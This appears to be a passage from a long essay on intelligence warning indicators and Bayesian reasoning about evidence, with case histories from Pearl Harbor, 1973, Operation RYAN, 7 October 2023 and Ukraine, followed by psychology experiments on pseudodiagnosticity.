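Grabo distinguished indicators from indications, terms that outsiders use interchangeably. An indicator is a step the adversary should or may take in preparing for war, so analysts put it on a list. An indication is information that the adversary is taking such a step, or any other information that gives some insight into his plans. For example, "the army recalls its reservists" may stay on a list for twenty years as an indicator, and a credible report of a recall would be an indication.

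### Where the entries come from

Some indicators on these lists follow from logic and long precedent. Any state that intends to attack has to supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and give the order. Most states also prepare their own public.

Such entries are too general to help much in watching a particular army, so analysts draw more specific ones from the state's military doctrine, laws and plans. For example, if a country's service law lets the army recall reservists for no more than three months in peacetime, an analyst can add the entry "reservists kept longer than three months", because a breach could mean that the government has secretly passed wartime decrees. The heading "mobilization of manpower" may grow into a dozen or more entries this way.

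The remaining source is the state's behaviour in its last real crisis, which Grabo valued more than any amount of theory. She preferred crises that had ended in fighting, because when a crisis fades away, nobody can be sure which of the state's actions were preparations for war. She also warned that this evidence becomes outdated as armies change their procedures.

Analysts group the entries by subject, such as military, political and economic. They used to sort them into long-range, intermediate and short-range steps as well, but experience led them to stop. An army may take a step that normally comes last, such as issuing ammunition, months before it attacks, or it may compress every step into a few days. Reports can also arrive weeks after the event. Analysts deleted some very slow preparations, such as a programme to build submarines, because these are little help in judging whether a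 war is coming.

Grabo expected only a small fraction of the entries on a long list to occur in a major crisis, and agencies to detect even fewer. She still advised analysts to keep entries for events they would probably never detect, in case they got a lucky report. She thought the most useful result of making a list might be what its writers learned while arguing over it. Few of them needed to consult it once it was finished, and collectors in the field mostly left their copies in the safe.

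For daily work she recommended a chronology, in which the analyst records every odd development, confirmed or not, under the date it happened, not the date the report came in. This matters because one decision usually produces actions in several fields. If a change in a government's propaganda coincides with its first secret call-up of reservists, the analyst can suspect a common decision behind both. Filing the reports by date of arrival may put them six weeks apart.

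### Why a count is not a warning

Grabo wrote that the "mere ticking off of items" had never produced a warning and never would. One reason is that some indicators are much stronger evidence than others. She told analysts to ask how rare a development is, how often it has occurred in peacetime, including in crises that ended without war, and how likely it would be if the state were not preparing to fight. Answering these questions means estimating the denominator of the likelihood ratio. States often move troops but almost never put the whole country on a war footing or hand control of nuclear weapons to field commanders, and she rejected the common remark that all indicators are ambiguous. She had little interest in the formula itself and thought Bayes' rule useful mainly because it made people examine each item. She noted that analysts would lower their ratios if the resulting odds were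 higher than they felt comfortable with.

A count also depends on how much people are reporting. In a crisis, the number of items an analyst receives may grow tenfold, and many of them repeat what arrived two days earlier. Then, in the last week or two before an attack, new indications often become scarcer because the attacker has finished most of his preparations, so a running total would level off when the danger was greatest.

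Some of the most important signs do not appear on any indicator list. Grabo told analysts to collect anomalies, or departures from normal behaviour that they could not explain, because every crisis she had studied contained them. Critics objected that a chronology makes unrelated events look connected merely because they happened at about the same time. She replied that analysts nearly always judged more of the information relevant after a crisis than they had at the time.

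That answer is weak because it is based only on periods that ended in crises. An analyst also needs to know how many anomalies occur in months when no crisis follows. By Grabo's own rough figure, things are "pretty normal" about 95 percent of the time, so most anomalies may occur in quiet months even if each of those months has far fewer of them. The Defense Warning Network, which runs warning for the US military, has a partial remedy. According to Proctor, analysts following its handbook write a "statement of normalcy" when they develop indicators, so they can compare an odd event with a description they wrote before it happened.

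### Intentions, capabilities and silence

Under an old military rule, intelligence officers should estimate what an enemy can do, not what it intends to do. Grabo accepted this rule for field commanders, who must prepare for anything the enemy can do, but a government wants to know whether the attack will come. She also denied that capabilities are easier to estimate than intentions. In the 1950s, for example, the United States considerably overestimated the Soviet missile force.

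She thought the best single sign of intention was often a sudden, large buildup of capability, because states seldom pay for one unless they expect to use it. Calling up half a million reservists is expensive and takes workers out of the economy, so a bluffing state is less likely to do it than one that intends to fight. A call-up is therefore better evidence of intention than a threatening speech, which either state can make easily.

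Grabo proposed five questions for judging whether a military buildup will lead to an attack. Is the leadership committed to its objective? Could force achieve it? Is the military capability in place, or nearly so? Have the political options run out? Is the risk tolerable? If every answer is yes, an attack is likely, and each no makes it less likely. The questions assume that leaders reason as the analyst does, and Grabo admitted that using them would not have led analysts to predict the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba in 1962.

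She also wanted analysts to record what the adversary had not done. In a true negative indication, the adversary has demonstrably not taken a step that should precede an attack. Analysts easily confuse this with a step they have no information about, so she told them to avoid the phrase "we have no evidence that" when they had little chance of getting the evidence. A field officer who cables "troop movements, negative" should add which roads and depots he checked.

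How much an analyst should infer from hearing nothing depends on how likely her sources were to report the event. Suppose, with invented numbers, that armies issue live ammunition to front-line units in 90 percent of cases when they are about to attack, and in 5 percent of cases otherwise. If her sources would report this nine times in ten, hearing nothing gives a likelihood ratio of (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.19 / 0.955, or about 0.2, which is strong evidence against an attack. If they would report it only two times in ten, the ratio is 0.82 / 0.99, or about 0.83, and she should hardly change her mind.

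### One list for each scenario

Most Cold War lists were built around one hypothesis, that the adversary would attack. Grabo wanted analysts to judge every item against several hypotheses, including peace, but found that in a crisis they seldom had time. Later writers built the comparison into the lists. The CIA's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009) tells analysts to write down competing scenarios and list the events they would expect under each. They then pick the most likely scenario by the number of indicators that have changed, which is close to the counting that Grabo rejected.

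Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, two former CIA officers, collected methods of this kind in a 2010 handbook. A set of training slides, Pherson Associates' *Indicators* (2012), defines an indicator as a set of observable things that would be very unlikely to occur together unless the phenomenon were present. It lists five qualities of a good one:

- Observable and collectible: someone can realistically see it and report it. This is stricter than Grabo's advice to keep entries that analysts would probably never detect.
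- Valid: it really bears on the thing the analyst wants to know.
- Reliable: different observers would record the same thing.
- Stable: it keeps its meaning long enough for comparisons over time.
- Unique: it points to one phenomenon and not to several.

Pherson Associates ask for tangible definitions to make descriptive indicators reliable. Their example rates the strength of an insurgency on five levels. At the lowest, rebels enter the country only for cross-border raids. At the highest, they have abandoned most of their camps abroad and their families are moving home.

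The slides then introduce the Indicators Validator, a procedure for finding indicators that don't help distinguish between scenarios. The analyst writes mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a table and the indicators down the side. She rates each indicator under each scenario as highly likely, likely, could appear, unlikely or highly unlikely. Then she moves the most diagnostic rows to the top and deletes those with few low ratings, since an indicator that is likely under every scenario is not diagnostic. In the firm's example, which compares four ways the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba might attack, the top indicator is highly likely if the group uses suicide bombers and highly unlikely otherwise.

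The forecaster who suspects that an alliance is weakening could apply the procedure to three scenarios for the next three years. In the first, the allies stop trusting each other. In the second, they trust each other as before but have less money. In the third, they shift effort from field exercises to shared cyber defence. The ratings in this example are invented.

| Indicator | Trust fails | Money runs short | Tasks change | Decision |
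|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies share less intelligence | Highly likely | Unlikely | Highly unlikely | Keep |
| Allies open a joint cyber command | Highly unlikely | Unlikely | Highly likely | Keep |
| Allies' own national exercises shrink too | Unlikely | Highly likely | Unlikely | Keep |
| A member gives formal notice of leaving | Unlikely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely | Keep |
| Allies cut joint exercises by a quarter | Likely | Likely | Likely | Drop |
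| Leaders quarrel in public | Highly likely | Highly likely | Highly likely | Drop |

The public quarrel is still a poor indicator. The cut in exercises was a good one, with a likelihood ratio of 3.5, when the only alternative was that the alliance was as strong as ever. It fails here because the new alternatives are specific and each explains a cut. If the forecaster had included a scenario in which nothing changes, she would have kept it. The Validator therefore tests an indicator only against the scenarios that someone has written down.

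The verbal scale also loses some information. A formal notice of leaving had a likelihood ratio of 300, but in the table its two probabilities, 0.3 and 0.001, become "unlikely" and "highly unlikely". These ratings are only one step apart, so the row looks weaker than the one on intelligence sharing. The rule for deleting rows can also mislead an analyst who applies it literally, because an event that is highly unlikely under every scenario has many low ratings but doesn't help distinguish the scenarios. She should look at how much the ratings differ across the row.

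### The steps that must come first

In 2022 a former CIA analyst proposed in the agency's journal that analysts judging whether an event will happen should instead start by assuming it is possible and asking what would have to happen first. They would then look for a general theory of such events, for example how armies prepare offensives or how insurgencies grow, turn it into a sequence of steps for the case at hand, and judge which step the actor has reached. The proposal gives most weight to capabilities in use. An armoured brigade driving towards the border is much stronger evidence of intention than the same brigade in its barracks.

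The position on the pathway determines the probability. The proposal illustrates this with a gas leak in a house. With at most faint traces of gas, an explosion is unlikely (1 to 20 percent). A definite leak in the basement makes it possible (20 to 50 percent), a basement full of gas makes it likely (50 to 80 percent), and gas throughout the house makes it highly likely.

A pathway of necessary steps has an advantage over a list of loose signs. If a step is truly necessary, an analyst who can confirm that nobody has taken it has strong evidence that the event is not close. But a position on the pathway does not by itself yield a percentage. Suppose that a member state can leave an alliance only after a party that wants to leave has entered its government, the government has opened a formal review, and parliament has voted to go. Suppose also that 40 percent of such governments open a review,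 30 percent of reviews end in a vote to leave, and 90 percent of those votes lead to departure. When the party enters government, the probability of departure is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 11 percent. After the review opens it is 27 percent, and after the vote it is 90 percent. An analyst who called departure "likely" because the country had taken two of the three steps would greatly overestimate its probability. The percentages have to come from how often earlier actors went on from each step to the next. The proposal does include a check for whether the actor has a history of feints, which is part of estimating those rates. Its author tried the method only on past crises with known outcomes.

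### Claims with no adversary

No one controls whether an alliance will lose its cohesion or whether taste will remain human. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a training aid based on more than two dozen cases of surprise between 1939 and 2010, separates sudden hostile acts by one actor from two kinds of change that no one controls. A system shock is the abrupt failure or transformation of a complex system, such as a revolution or a financial panic. A tectonic transformation, such as an industrial revolution, builds up over years or decades. Hostile acts are hard to foresee because of secrecy and deception. The evidence of slow transformations is public, but it is spread over too many places for anyone to follow all of it. In its summary, the training aid recommends a regular review of warning indicators only for hostile acts. For slow change, it suggests asking experts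 from several fields what is driving the system and writing scenarios so that analysts consider a wider range of outcomes.

A shift of taste from people to machines would be a slow change that nobody directs, so a forecaster cannot use the parts of the method that depend on a plan, such as reading doctrine, waiting for an order or tracing several events to one decision. The pathways are also less certain, since an undirected change can usually happen in more than one way. Forecasters may even have to reverse Grabo's presumption that visible preparations are only part of the whole. An army hides its preparations, whereas a company that sells AI models has every reason to advertise the models' taste, so the public evidence may overstate the change.

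The habits that depend only on comparison still work. A researcher can still ask how often a sign appears when the claim is false, date events by when they happened, write an indicator list for each rival claim, and separate signs that did not appear from signs nobody looked for. The absence of a sign may even be more informative than it is in military warning, because nobody is suppressing the evidence.

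One of Pherson Associates' lists involves no adversary. It gives the signs doctors use to recognise melanoma: asymmetry, an irregular border, changes in colour, a growing diameter and evolution over time. The list is useful because doctors have compared a great many harmless moles with malignant ones. A forecaster of alliances has far fewer cases to compare. For taste, the closest set of past cases may be the skills, from chess to Go, that people once expected machines never to master.

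## Case histories of warnings heeded, ignored and misread

Analysts who watch for surprise attacks learned much from Pearl Harbor. By 1941 the United States was reading Japan's diplomatic code, yet the attack of 7 December surprised it. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter used the records of the official investigations to find out why. She called information that points to a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or contradictory information around it noise. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into areas and report which ships lay in each. The request now looks like preparation for an air raid, but Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, such as Panama and Manila, and most of the American officers who read the messages took them for routine espionage.

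Much of the noise before Pearl Harbor was accurate. In late November 1941, Washington warned its Pacific commanders that Japan might strike the Philippines, Thailand or Borneo, and within weeks Japan attacked all three. The signs were good evidence that war was coming but poor evidence of where it would start, so the same report can be a signal on one question and noise on another.

### Israel, October 1973

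Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. A commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court, concluded the next spring that military intelligence had received ample warning signs and misread them. Intelligence officers had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike airfields deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis now call this assumption "the Conception".

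Israeli analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the bombers it wanted. This assumption was originally based on good intelligence. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser, was passing documents to the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, which showed that President Anwar Sadat had set this condition. In October 1972 Sadat dropped it and told his generals to plan a limited war with the weapons they had. Reports of the change reached Israel, but the analysts kept watching for the aircraft. Egypt's lack of bombers had been strong evidence against war in 1971, but Sadat's change of plan meant it was almost no evidence by 1973.

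In September the Israelis saw Syria move tanks and artillery forward on the Golan Heights. Israel had shot down a dozen Syrian aircraft in an air battle on 13 September, so they thought Syria feared another attack or was preparing a small act of revenge. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, that the Syrian army was in position to attack. Egypt meanwhile moved guns and bridging equipment up to the Suez Canal, and the Israelis attributed that to a large autumn exercise.

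The exercise was a cover. Egypt's planners could leave their troops in view if they made such sights normal, and they had called up reservists and sent them home many times that year. In the last days they announced that more reservists were going home, while soldiers fished and swam in the canal in view of the Israeli posts. An exercise explains nearly every military sign on an indicator list at once. It makes each sign more likely in peacetime, which moves its likelihood ratio towards 1.

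Some signs did not fit the view that Egypt was only holding an exercise. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a young intelligence lieutenant in Israel's Southern Command, wrote on 1 and 3 October that the exercise might be a disguise for war, but his superior did not pass this on. On 4 October the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, and nobody could explain the evacuation well. The next day Israeli military intelligence issued a paper describing the Egyptian deployment in alarming detail, but still concluded that war was unlikely.

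Israel's leaders also relied on secret listening devices in Egypt for a final warning of attack. According to the historian Uri Bar-Joseph in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, let his superiors believe that the devices were switched on when they were not. The leaders took the silence as reassurance, but it had a likelihood ratio of 1, because a device that is switched off is silent whether or not an attack is coming.

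Similar reports of a coming attack had arrived in spring 1973. Zeira judged war unlikely, but the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, raised the level of readiness and kept it up until August, at a cost of tens of millions of Israeli pounds. No attack came. The false alarm improved Zeira's reputation and made it harder for Elazar to ask for the same measures in October. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, notes that Israeli leaders also hesitated because they feared that calling up the reserves would damage the economy and might encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.

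Zeira had earned little of that credit, because wars are rare and a forecast of "no war" is nearly always right. The spring alert may not even have been a false alarm. Egyptian planners had considered May as a possible date. Sadat later described the preparations as part of his deception, but nobody can rule out that the Israeli alert influenced him.

Late on 5 October 1973 Marwan told the head of the Mossad, in London, that war would begin the next day at sunset. The war began at about two in the afternoon, when Israel had hardly started to mobilise. American analysts had also seen the build-up, and their own post-mortem called their judgment "quite simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong.

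### Why Betts expected more failures

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the American political scientist Richard Betts observed that in cases like this one, leaders who suffer a surprise have usually received some warning. The failure lies more often in how people judged the evidence, or what they decided to do about it, than in what their agencies collected. The evidence in such cases is ambiguous, and Betts argued that each reform that guards against one error makes another more likely. If analysts sound the alarm earlier, they will raise more false alarms, and leaders will stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues soon treat the objections as a ritual. If more agencies report directly to the leader, he can choose the report he prefers. Betts concluded that governments should expect some surprises and prepare to survive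 them.

As a forecast, "some warnings will fail" is nearly impossible to refute. The claim that missed attacks trade off against false alarms is more informative. It holds when only the warning threshold changes, but a better indicator can reduce both kinds of error. Israel's listening devices might have been such an indicator. Later events support Betts more strongly on institutional reform. Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit after 1973, and it still had one when Hamas launched its surprise attack in October 2023.

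### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, told a conference of its senior officers that the United States was actively preparing for nuclear war. Its chairman, Yuri Andropov, set up Operation RYAN, named after the Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack", to detect an attack in advance. The list of signs survives in the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which it shared with the Stasi, East Germany's security service. Many entries describe things that happen in Western capitals for ordinary reasons.

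| What officers were to watch for | An ordinary reason for it |
|---|---|
| Many official cars parked at the White House | A budget dispute or a foreign visit |
| Officials cancelling trips or returning early from holiday | A scandal, an illness or a crisis elsewhere |
| Campaigns for blood donation on radio and television | A seasonal shortage of blood |
| Mass slaughter of livestock | Drought or expensive feed |
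| The largest museums closing | Repairs |
| Troops kept in garrison for exercises | Exercises |

An officer checking the list in October 1983 would have found several of these signs within a week, although no nuclear attack was being prepared. After a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut, President Reagan cut short a golfing weekend and returned to Washington for emergency meetings. Two days after the bombing, American troops invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada.

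Schaefer, Jones and Fischer report in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a study of the Stasi's files, that the catalogue eventually held 292 indicators. The Stasi reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of them. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA officer, found no sign that either service had ranked or weighted the indicators, or decided how many would amount to a warning. If each of the 226 occurred for innocent reasons in one month out of twenty, a rate invented for illustration, about 11 would appear in an average quiet month.

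Some entries in the catalogue ruled out innocent explanations in advance. They included the possibility that museums might close "under the pretext of repair work" and that troops might stay in their garrisons under the pretext of exercises. Soviet and East German spies inside NATO knew that its crisis procedures were meant to detect a Soviet attack in time to defend against it. According to Fischer, their services simply declared that the same procedures could also serve an attack, so both innocent and hostile explanations counted as evidence for the charge, as they had in the witch trials.

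The reporting system made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, described "a vicious circle" in which Moscow required officers to report alarming information even if they doubted it, then became alarmed by the reports and asked for more. The reports were therefore not independent evidence. Officers in London also had to watch the price of blood, although, as the Nuclear Museum points out, nobody in Britain paid donors.

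Some of RYAN's indicators were sensible, though the programme is usually mocked for the blood price. Nate Jones, who studied the files with Fischer, thinks the full list looks more rational than the shorter version Gordievsky published. Officers were also to watch for air force crews loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft outside the alert force, and for missile submarines hurrying out of their bases, both of which are rare in peacetime. The compilers listed these with the car park and gave no reason to weigh them differently.

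In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East German spy chief Markus Wolf that the indicators needed to be more precise. He also worried about being deceived by them. Wolf wrote that someone had to keep checking whether a development was really a crisis. The monthly reports still continued until 1989.

### How real was the 1983 war scare?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Gordievsky later wrote that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its offices abroad urgent telegrams about a nonexistent alert at American bases. One explanation Moscow suggested was that the countdown to a nuclear attack had begun. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

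The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that obtains secret government records, has published much of the evidence that NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983 caused a serious scare. Leonard Perroots, then the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the Soviet alert during the exercise and advised against matching it. In a January 1989 memorandum, he reported that the alert of one Soviet air army had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". His memorandum prompted an inquiry by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose staff conducted more than 75 interviews. In 1990 the board wrote that it had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and added that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". When the board's report became public, the National Security Archive (2015) took it as showing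 that the scare was real. The State Department has since removed 15 pages on the subject, including Perroots's memorandum, from its official history.

Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, accepts that the period was tense but rejects the claim that the Able Archer exercise nearly led to war. The claim that RYAN linked the exercise to a feared attack rests almost entirely on Gordievsky's recollections. Gordievsky's documents prove that RYAN existed but do not mention Able Archer. In 1983 RYAN was still closer to a research project than to a working alarm, and the Stasi's systematic collection began only in 1985. Soviet officials' memoirs recall the shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983 as the great danger of those years, and do not mention Able Archer. In July 1981 Andropov had told the head of the Stasi that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to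 start a war". Miles also points out that American documents are weak evidence of what the Soviets believed. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 had concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war.

Part of the disagreement is about which claim the evidence supports. It is fairly well established that some Soviet air units went on unusual alert, since two senior CIA officials who reviewed Perroots's account agreed that the posture was abnormally high. A Soviet General Staff journal also complained in February 1984 that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell from preparations for a real attack. But a cautious army might raise its alert during any large enemy exercise, so the alert is much weaker evidence that leaders in Moscow expected an attack or considered striking first. There is little other evidence for that besides Gordievsky's account. The Soviet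 records that might settle the question, especially the KGB's, remain closed.

### Israel, 7 October 2023

Hamas gunmen from Gaza broke into southern Israel on the morning of 7 October 2023 and, with others who followed them, killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. Israel had held a version of the plan for more than a year. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in The New York Times in November 2023 that Israel had code-named the roughly 40-page document Jericho Wall. It described a barrage of rockets, drones that would knock out the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot. Israeli officers judged that Hamas could not carry it out.

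In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit reported that Hamas had held a day-long exercise that closely followed its own attack plan. A colonel praised her work but called the scenario imaginary. She replied that it was a plan designed to start a war. An adversary's own plan is one of the best sources of indicators an analyst can have, and the exercise was one of those indicators.

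The Israeli military's inquiries, whose main results it published in February 2025, found that for years the intelligence services had believed that Hamas was deterred, wanted economic calm in Gaza and would attack mainly with rockets. The military had planned for a raid by dozens of fighters at a few points along the border. On 7 October 2023, about 5,000 people crossed in several waves at dozens of places.

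Hamas stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and the smaller group Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023. Israeli officers took this as proof that Hamas was deterred. But Hamas would also have stayed out if it was saving its forces for a large attack, so its restraint was weak evidence of deterrence.

On the night of 6 October 2023, Israeli intelligence noticed several unusual signs. In the best known, Hamas operatives switched on dozens of Israeli SIM cards, which would let their phones work inside Israel. They had done this before without attacking. Senior officers conferred by telephone in the early hours and considered that Hamas might be holding an exercise or preparing to defend against an Israeli strike. They ordered further checks and small precautions but no general alert, partly because a visible reaction might have revealed what Israel could overhear. Hamas attacked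 at 6:29 that morning.

Each sign had an innocent explanation, as in 1973. The officers on the telephone seem to have asked whether that evening's signs were enough to overturn a settled belief. The same signs were much stronger evidence when combined with the captured Jericho Wall plan and the July exercise. In November 2025, a committee of retired officers led by Sami Turgeman, a former head of Israel's Southern Command, judged some of the inquiries inadequate and criticised the military for never properly examining its handling of the plan.

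### Ukraine, 2021 to 2022

In March and April 2021 Russia gathered about 100,000 troops near Ukraine and in Crimea. On 22 April its defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, declared the exercises a success and ordered the troops home. Many left, but much of their heavy equipment stayed. Troop numbers grew again in the autumn. By then, anyone who had raised the alarm in spring had a false alarm on their record, much as Elazar had.

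American officials warned more loudly the second time. According to a Washington Post reconstruction by Shane Harris and colleagues in August 2022, they obtained intelligence on Russia's war plans in autumn 2021 and presented it to President Biden that October. On 28 January 2022 Reuters reported, citing American officials, that Russia had moved blood and other supplies for treating casualties towards the border. Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe, told Reuters that the blood did not guarantee an attack, but that no army would attack without it.

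RYAN's officers had also watched blood supplies, but mostly donation. Health services appeal for donors in peace and war alike. Stored red cells last about six weeks, so an army that sends them to the front and does not fight will probably waste them. Suppose, with invented figures, that blood drives have a probability of 0.9 before a war and 0.8 in an ordinary season, and that moving blood to field units has a probability of 0.9 before an invasion and 0.05 during an exercise or a bluff. The likelihood ratios are about 1.1 for blood drives and 18 for moving blood. The KGB did include indicators closer to the second kind, such as dispersing blood banks to safer areas and adding mobile stations with blood supplies, but it listed them with the donation campaigns without distinguishing them.

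Even the better sign was uncertain, because a Ukrainian deputy defence minister denied the Reuters report the next day and the anonymous officials it cited might have been mistaken. Other medical signs, such as field hospitals, were weaker. Researchers studying public images had reported one at a Russian camp in the spring of 2021, and the troops later went home.

Supply movements had helped expose a real attack before. In July 1990 Charles Allen, the US national intelligence officer for warning, saw many trucks heading south through Iraq, which indicated that the government was diverting civilian transport to the army. He concluded that the build-up near Kuwait was not a bluff. On 25 July he put the chance of an attack above 60 percent. Most senior officials trusted the assurances of Arab leaders instead, and Iraq invaded on 2 August.

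In February 2022 Russia again used exercises and announcements to explain its troop build-up near Ukraine. It held joint manoeuvres in Belarus and on 15 February said that some units were returning to base. American officials replied that more troops were arriving. Russia invaded on 24 February.

France and Germany had seen much of the same evidence and doubted that Russia would invade. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Ikani traces the doubt partly to earlier American failures, above all the false claims about Iraq's weapons two decades before and the surprise at the fall of Kabul in August 2021. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, gave Le Monde a different reason in March 2022, saying that French analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much harm. They were largely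 right about the harm, but wrong to assume that President Putin saw it too. American analysts correctly predicted the invasion but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

### Success by degrees

Ikani argues that the usual division into successes and failures cannot describe a case like 2022, when the same warning succeeded in Washington and failed in Paris. Her typology has three dimensions for grading a warning process: analytical (whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time), process (whether the warning reached the people who could act), and political (whether those people took it seriously). Each dimension receives one of five grades, which are full success, near success, a mixed middle grade, significant failure and complete failure.

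Ikani applied this to three cases. American agencies detected Russian hackers in the Democratic Party's computers in 2015 and identified them correctly, which she grades as a full analytical success. But an FBI agent who telephoned the party reached its general help desk, where an employee doubted that he was really from the FBI, and she calls that a significant process failure. She finds that Britain's handling of COVID-19 failed on all three dimensions. Before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, European Union staff there reported troop movements, and the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden warned their colleagues. Others dismissed the two ministers as hawks who had raised false alarms before. Ikani grades the process a near success and the political response a significant failure.

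The grades help to locate a fault. If leaders ignore an accurate warning, for example, reforming the analysts will achieve little. Israel's faults in 1973 were partly analytical, because military intelligence told the government that war was unlikely, and partly political, because the leaders feared the cost of mobilising. The typology is less useful for RYAN, an elaborate warning system that watched for an attack nobody intended, because all five grades apply only to real threats. The assessor also assigns the grades by her own judgment, after she knows the outcome.

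### What case histories cannot show

Historians and inquiries mostly choose cases because a surprise occurred. Ikani observes that successes are less visible and often stay classified. Grabo defended the use of indicators by pointing out that analysts who used them had correctly forecast both North Korea's attack in 1950 and China's entry into the war. Her argument, like her defence of chronologies, leaves out the times when no attack followed.

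Histories rarely cover military build-ups that end quietly, so a warning sign can look more reliable than it is. Suppose a historian studies ten surprise attacks and finds that the attacker cancelled military leave before nine of them. If armies also cancelled leave in 60 of 200 build-ups that ended quietly, then only 9 of the 69 cancellations, or 13 percent, came before an attack.

False alarms are hard to count because a successful warning can look like one. If leaders act on a warning and the enemy calls off its attack, the analysts appear to have been wrong. If Putin had backed down in January 2022, many Europeans would probably have remembered the American warnings as another mistake. Conversely, an agency can claim to have deterred an attack that nobody planned.

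Knowing the outcome also changes how the evidence looks. Wohlstetter remarked that a signal is always clear after the event, because we then know which disaster it pointed to. The political scientist Robert Jervis warned in *Why Postmortems Fail* (2022) that people judge reasoning by its result, although analysts can be right for bad reasons and wrong for good ones. The SIM cards of 6 October now seem an obvious alarm. To judge how alarming they should have been that night, an inquiry would have to list every earlier night when Hamas switched on such cards and what happened the next morning.

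## Experiments on structured analysis and on how people choose evidence

In 1979 Michael Doherty and colleagues at Bowling Green State University found that most people don't ask how common a sign is when the explanation they favour is false. Most participants asked for more data about one hypothesis and skipped the figure that would have let them compare it with its rival. The researchers called this pseudodiagnosticity, because people then drew conclusions from data that only seemed diagnostic.

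Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, repeated the task with 167 psychology students. Each student imagined having found a pot with a wide mouth and curved handles while diving. It came from either Coral Island or Shell Island, and each island had registered about 1,000 pots. On Coral Island, 61 percent of pots had wide mouths and 52 percent had curved handles. On Shell Island, the figures were 66 and 58 percent. Stickers hid all four figures, and the student could peel off two. Students who uncovered both Coral figures saw that each feature was common there and tended to answer "Coral", although both features were slightly more common on Shell. They needed the figures for the same feature on both islands to calculate a likelihood ratio. Only 38 of the 167 students chose such a pair for their first pot.

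After each of four pots, the students learned which island was correct. Eighty of them also had to uncover a third figure, which always completed a proper comparison. By the fourth pot, 71 percent of this group chose a useful pair, compared with 33 percent of the others. Students learned little from feedback alone, and sometimes they learned the wrong thing. Among those who saw no third figure, all 41 who had got the third pot right with a useless pair chose a useless pair again on the fourth. An analyst whose poor method happens to produce a correct forecast gets the same encouragement.

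People choose evidence much better when they can see how common it is under both hypotheses. Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996), in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, compared two kinds of experiment. In one, people had to find out whether an invisible creature was a Glom or a Fizo, using a list of the percentage of each species with each feature. For example, 10 percent of Gloms and 50 percent of Fizos wore hula hoops, while 28 percent of Gloms and 32 percent of Fizos ate iron ore. Nearly everyone asked about features like the hula hoops. In the other, 65 advanced medical students learned that 84 percent of patients with disease A had a rash, and could uncover one more figure before making a diagnosis. Only 11 students asked how common the symptom was in disease B in both of the two problems they were given.

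A third experiment that Doherty and colleagues describe is closer to a forecaster's work, because people had to think up their own questions. They came up with questions that separated two hypotheses when the experimenters named a specific alternative, but not when the alternative was unspecified.

### Was it a mistake?

Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, argue that the usual choice in these experiments may be rational. The medical students had to name the likelier disease, so the best figure to uncover was the one that would most improve their chance of being right. Suppose a student treats every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely for each hidden figure. Her patient has a rash and a fever, and she knows that 84 percent of patients with disease A get the rash. By Bayes' rule, her chance of naming the right disease is 63 percent if she uncovers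 nothing more. It rises only to 64 percent if she learns how often disease B causes a rash, but to 68 percent if she learns how often disease A causes a fever. The rash figure for disease B will seldom be above 84 percent, so it will seldom change her diagnosis, whereas a very low fever figure for disease A would change it.

If the visible figure is 35 percent instead of 84, the same calculation favours asking about the rival disease, and most people did so in an experiment with that figure. The objection therefore fits the results well and removes much of the evidence that people are irrational. Crupi and colleagues add that the objection doesn't show that people judge diagnosticity well, only that these experiments can't be used to determine whether they do.

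The objection matters less to a forecaster, because she can get more than one additional figure. She can estimate how often sound alliances cut their exercises and how often weakening ones do.

### The analysis of competing hypotheses

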